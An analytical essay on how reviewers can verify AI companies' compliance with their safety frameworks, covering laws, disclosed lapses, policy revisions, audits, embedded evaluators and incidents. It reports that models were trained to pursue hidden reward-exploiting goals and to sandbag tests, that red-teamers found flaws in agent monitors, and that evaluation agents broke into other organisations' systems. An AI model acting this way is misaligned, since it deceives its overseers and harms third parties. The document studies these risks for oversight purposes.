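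SB 53 therefore requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't require the framework to be adequate. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the law requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer promises it can break.

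The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Legislators also exempted false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Bad publicity may deter a large company more than the fine does.

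The European Union comes closer to testing adequacy. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They assess themselves, but they must give the results to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

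New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California in requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safeguards, which is a form of adequacy review. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This might have made it easier to find a trustworthy auditor, but it would not have tested any company's framework.

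### Disclosed lapses and alleged breaches

Missing publications are the easiest lapses to document. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's safety tests and limitations, and published one the following month. Anyone could see the card was missing, but xAI's safety framework was still a draft, so it was harder to say that the company had broken a binding commitment. SB 53 has since made transparency reports a legal requirement, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

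Outsiders usually learn about lapses inside a company only if it discloses them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy without first updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
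- It ran some tests without basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Its tests in one area were not designed to show that models were still a safe distance below the danger threshold, as the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That seems right for the missed deadline, especially as staff used the extra days to improve the tests. The missing methods are more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Counting breaches would give these two lapses equal weight.

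Counting reported lapses would also penalise honesty, because a company that reports none may not have looked for any. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of Anthropic's later disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured that the company had revealed more than it was obliged to.

Other alleged breaches depend on undefined words. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the duty to publish began when the first partners received access, weeks before the public announcement. But Anthropic's policy didn't define "public release", so a reviewer would first have to decide what the company had promised.

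OpenAI faces a similar dispute, with possible legal consequences. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged the release broke OpenAI's safety framework and therefore SB 53. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

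OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it had already called its own wording "ambiguous". It explained that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

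Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance is hard to verify. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed that the model lacked this ability. Some evidence in the system card suggests otherwise. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI thought that its own results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Neither observation proves that the model had dangerous autonomy, but OpenAI had not set a threshold for it, so nobody could say how close the model was to having it.

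OpenAI would have a weaker case under the Midas Project's reading, because it wrote that its monitoring of models used inside the company happened after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. The dispute therefore depends mainly on what one passage in the framework means. California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A compliance reviewer might have noticed the passage before the release, when OpenAI could have clarified it without seeming to make excuses.

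### Changing a commitment instead of breaking it

A company can also comply by rewriting the commitment. Anthropic responded to three of its four lapses in 2024 by changing the policy's text. For example, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, so the tests that were three days late would have been nearly three months early. Anthropic reasonably argued that a short deadline leads to rushed tests, but the same change would have suited a company that just wanted to test less often.

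Anthropic's February 2026 revision went much further and dropped its commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of Anthropic's plans are now public goals. It promises to grade its own progress on them but states that they are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping its old commitment. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old commitment and defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet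 easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. A compliance reviewer would have passed that version too, so an openly weaker promise is at least more honest.

The timing still invites suspicion, because two weeks before the revision Anthropic had said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A commitment to stop matters most when a company is close to having to keep it. Anthropic presents the timing as a virtue, since it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, says that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic responds that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Both can be true, because people may rely on a promise even when the company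 has reserved the right to change it.

The revision leaves a compliance reviewer with less to check. One of the new goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic reported within six weeks that it had launched them. That is easy to verify but is little evidence of whether its models are secure. An adequacy reviewer, though, now has more material to assess. Anthropic promises a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing its reasoning in some circumstances. When it announced the policy, it said that its current models did not require such a review. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

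The law may also cover a different document from the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, says it addresses its legal duties through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A company with separate documents could weaken or even break its voluntary policy without necessarily violating the framework that a regulator enforces. SB 53 also allows companies to change the enforced framework itself, if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

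Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, just as airlines should rewrite a procedure when a crew was right to depart from it. But an airline's reviewers usually have less to gain from relaxing a rule than a company has from releasing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, was the fifth version in under five months. A yearly reviewer should therefore apply each version to the period when it was in force, list every commitment the company has weakened since the last review, and report whether the company would have passed under the old wording. For the 2024 tests, the reviewer would report that they were three days late and that the company has since doubled the time allowed.

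## Assessing how well an AI company applies its safety framework

A compliance reviewer can confirm that a company ran a promised test, but she needs other evidence to tell whether the staff ran it well. She could grade the company's processes, give its staff problems whose answers she already knows, ask experts to examine their reasoning, or look at how they handle incidents. No one seems to have published a study of whether companies that do better on any of these measures cause less harm.

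### Process maturity

A maturity framework grades how consistently and how well a company runs a process, rather than just recording whether the process exists, as a yes/no control does. Homewood and colleagues apply a five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds.

| Level | What the reviewer would find |
|---|---|
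| 1. Reactive | Little or no forecasting |
| 2. Repeatable | A written process, forecasts on a regular cycle, and some influence on management decisions |
| 3. Defined and managed | A full process that staff follow consistently, with forecasts that managers always use when deciding how to prepare |
| 4. Sustained | Regular outside feedback, measures of each forecaster's accuracy, and updates when new information arrives |
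| 5. Optimized | Accuracy that consistently matches that of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), which the reviewer can recompute |

The company sets a target level for each process beforehand, often the third, and complies if it reaches that level. But it could reach the third level even if its forecasts were always wrong. Even the fourth level only requires staff to measure how accurate the forecasts are, so meeting the usual target depends more on being well organised than on forecasting well.

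At the fifth level, the reviewer could recompute the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose staff give four thresholds a 10%, 20%, 20% and 70% chance of being crossed within six months, and the model crosses only the last. Their score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 4, or 0.045. If the model had also crossed one of the thresholds they put at 20%, their score would have been 0.195. Because one surprise can more than quadruple the score, a reviewer would need dozens of forecasts to judge the forecasters. The thresholds would also need to be clear enough that everyone agrees when a model has crossed one.

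Maturity frameworks are common in software development, but companies rarely use them to check compliance. Homewood and colleagues warn that these frameworks are expensive to create and can lead companies to keep improving a process endlessly when a single fix would solve the problem.

### Tests with a known answer

A reviewer can measure skill more directly by planting a fault and seeing whether people find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to secretly exploit known flaws in the automated system that scores answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the model's goal then investigated it. Three found the goal, and the fourth was the only team without access to the training data and the model's internal parameters.

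The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the audit's quality, which is an advantage over the scales used to rate therapists and pilots. But four teams are too few to separate the effects of skill and access, and an objective that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

Auditors also have to recognise when nothing is wrong, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) included honest models. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. However, training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration brought out their full ability, a technique that testers could use.

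Later versions replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent working alone found the hidden goal from the first exercise in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many attempts. A company could use the same planted faults to compare human and automated auditors, or to check whether its auditors are improving.

Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises. In one, reported in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, reported in October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The number of vulnerabilities found can't be used to grade the safeguards,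 because it also depends on the attackers' skill and how much time they had. Having the same people repeat the attacks after the company has fixed what they found would be more informative.

### Expert reviews of a company's reasoning

Much of the skill in applying a safety framework is in interpreting ambiguous evidence, which is hard to test with questions that have known answers. Since 2025, METR has reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low. In the first review, METR saw an unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees.

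METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates each major claim on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. The review calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the risk report's main conclusion.

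The review concerned Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

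Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic had also counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question.

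METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR thought Anthropic had reached the right conclusion through inadequate reasoning. A reviewer who scored only the conclusion would have missed this weakness, which could matter a great deal with a more capable model.

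The review came too late to influence the model's release. METR started work on 6 March, when the model was already public, and published its findings on 8 May. It published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. METR recommends the original version, which covers the report as METR received it (METR, 2026). The original is the right version for judging skill, since a review of the corrected report would give Anthropic credit for a correction that METR prompted.

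Reviewers' access has varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR received extensive private data for its review of a different section of the same report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

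That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy sets it at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

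Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also means that readers have to trust METR's assessment of Anthropic's judgement.

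Psychotherapy researchers would ask whether a second team would give the same ratings. Anthropic could find out by giving another organisation the same files and asking it to rate the same claims without seeing METR's answers.

### How hard the company tried to find dangerous abilities

One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is how hard a company tries to draw out a model's abilities, which is usually called elicitation. In its summary, the institute credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation", but its experts could judge only what Anthropic had disclosed.

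Outside testers have more direct access to the model, though often only briefly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and used five tasks. METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much beyond the specific test settings.

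Outsiders could check fairly soon after a release how hard a company tried when it tested its model. They could repeat the company's tests and see how much higher they can push the scores. If they doubled a score within a month using tools that existed before the release, the company's testers probably hadn't tried hard enough. Outsiders could compare safety staff at several companies in the same way, although a model's public version may refuse tasks that the internal version would attempt.

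### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator could watch staff decide how long to test a model or which odd result to ignore, much as an observer in the cockpit jump seat watches a flight crew.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. For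 example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or send one away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on company policy, and that critics question whether an organisation that needs Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on it.

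Payment is another concern. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter from evaluators who argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

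OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear the same treatment will probably tell evaluators less, however much access the contracts allow.

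It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators improve a company's decisions. McCandlish says the November assessment is separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, so it can't be used to judge the programme's effect.

### Drills and real incidents

In an incident drill, a reviewer stages a problem and observes how staff respond. Homewood and colleagues list such drills among the most confidential kinds of evidence, and companies have published little about them. A good drill would produce simple measurements, such as how long staff took to notice the problem and then to contain it, and whether they told the right people.

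For example, a reviewer could have someone switch off a safety filter on a small share of test traffic without warning the team responsible. Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap was a real failure of this kind. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and, after disclosing it, took a less favourable view of a risk it had already rated. An unannounced drill might have shown much sooner that such a gap would go unnoticed.

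Real incidents are the closest thing this field has to outcomes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its agents were the likely attackers.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was discovered in August, after staff assembling files for METR noticed that the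 search had left some out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases but no others as serious.

The earlier scores gave little warning of these incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest in the Future of Life Institute's index, and OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment on evidence gathered before the incidents came to light. None of the index's indicators specifically covers whether companies keep their test systems off the internet. Safety frameworks are also supposed to make companies test a model's hacking ability, so a compliance reviewer who asked whether the tests took place could have counted the tests that caused the harm as evidence of compliance.

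The top-ranked companies aren't necessarily the most careless. They have some of the most capable models, and Anthropic found its incidents because it searched its transcripts. A company that never searched would have fewer recorded incidents.

### Why validation is so hard

To validate a measure, researchers would have to show that companies with better scores have better outcomes. SaferAI scored only 12 companies. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, far higher than the average correlation between a therapist's competence and patients' recovery. If the true correlation were 0.30, researchers would need about 85 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it.

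Studying releases instead of companies doesn't help much, because disasters are rare. Suppose a company has released 20 models without a disaster. If each release had carried a 14% chance of one, the company would still have had about a 5% chance of this record (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the record can't rule out an intolerable risk. Ruling out a risk above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 releases without a disaster. By then the models would have changed so much that the early releases would reveal little about the next one.

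The comparison would also have the same biases as comparisons between hospitals. Companies with the most dangerous models have the most that can go wrong, like surgeons who treat the sickest patients, and companies that monitor their systems best will record the most incidents. Surgical video ratings were easier to test because each surgeon had many patients.

Researchers could instead study more frequent events, such as planted incidents. If staff caught 27 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 73% to 98%. That is much more informative than 20 releases without incident, and a company could collect the data in a few months. Staff who catch planted incidents might still miss real ones, which may be subtler. Companies could start to check this by recording how long each real incident went unnoticed.

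### The case for checklists

These measures have had little validation, so a regulator could reasonably prefer a checklist. A checklist is cheap and doesn't need input from one of the few organisations that understand the most capable models. It is also much easier for a court to establish whether a company ran a test or published a report than whether its experts interpreted a survey well.

A checklist also leaves less room for favouritism. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back might persuade herself that a significant issue is minor, but she would find it harder to record that a test took place when it didn't.

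A checklist could also have prevented some of the failures of 2026. Before each evaluation, someone at Anthropic or its evaluation partner could have checked whether the supposedly isolated system could reach a public website. This check takes seconds and very little judgement. Outside testers use checklists too. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading.

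David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, thinks the problem goes deeper than specific rules. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his call for attention to companies' culture and adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way. A checklist also covers only the failures its writers thought of. The internet check became an obvious item only after someone discovered the misconfiguration, and searches, drills and outside attacks are ways to discover the next one.
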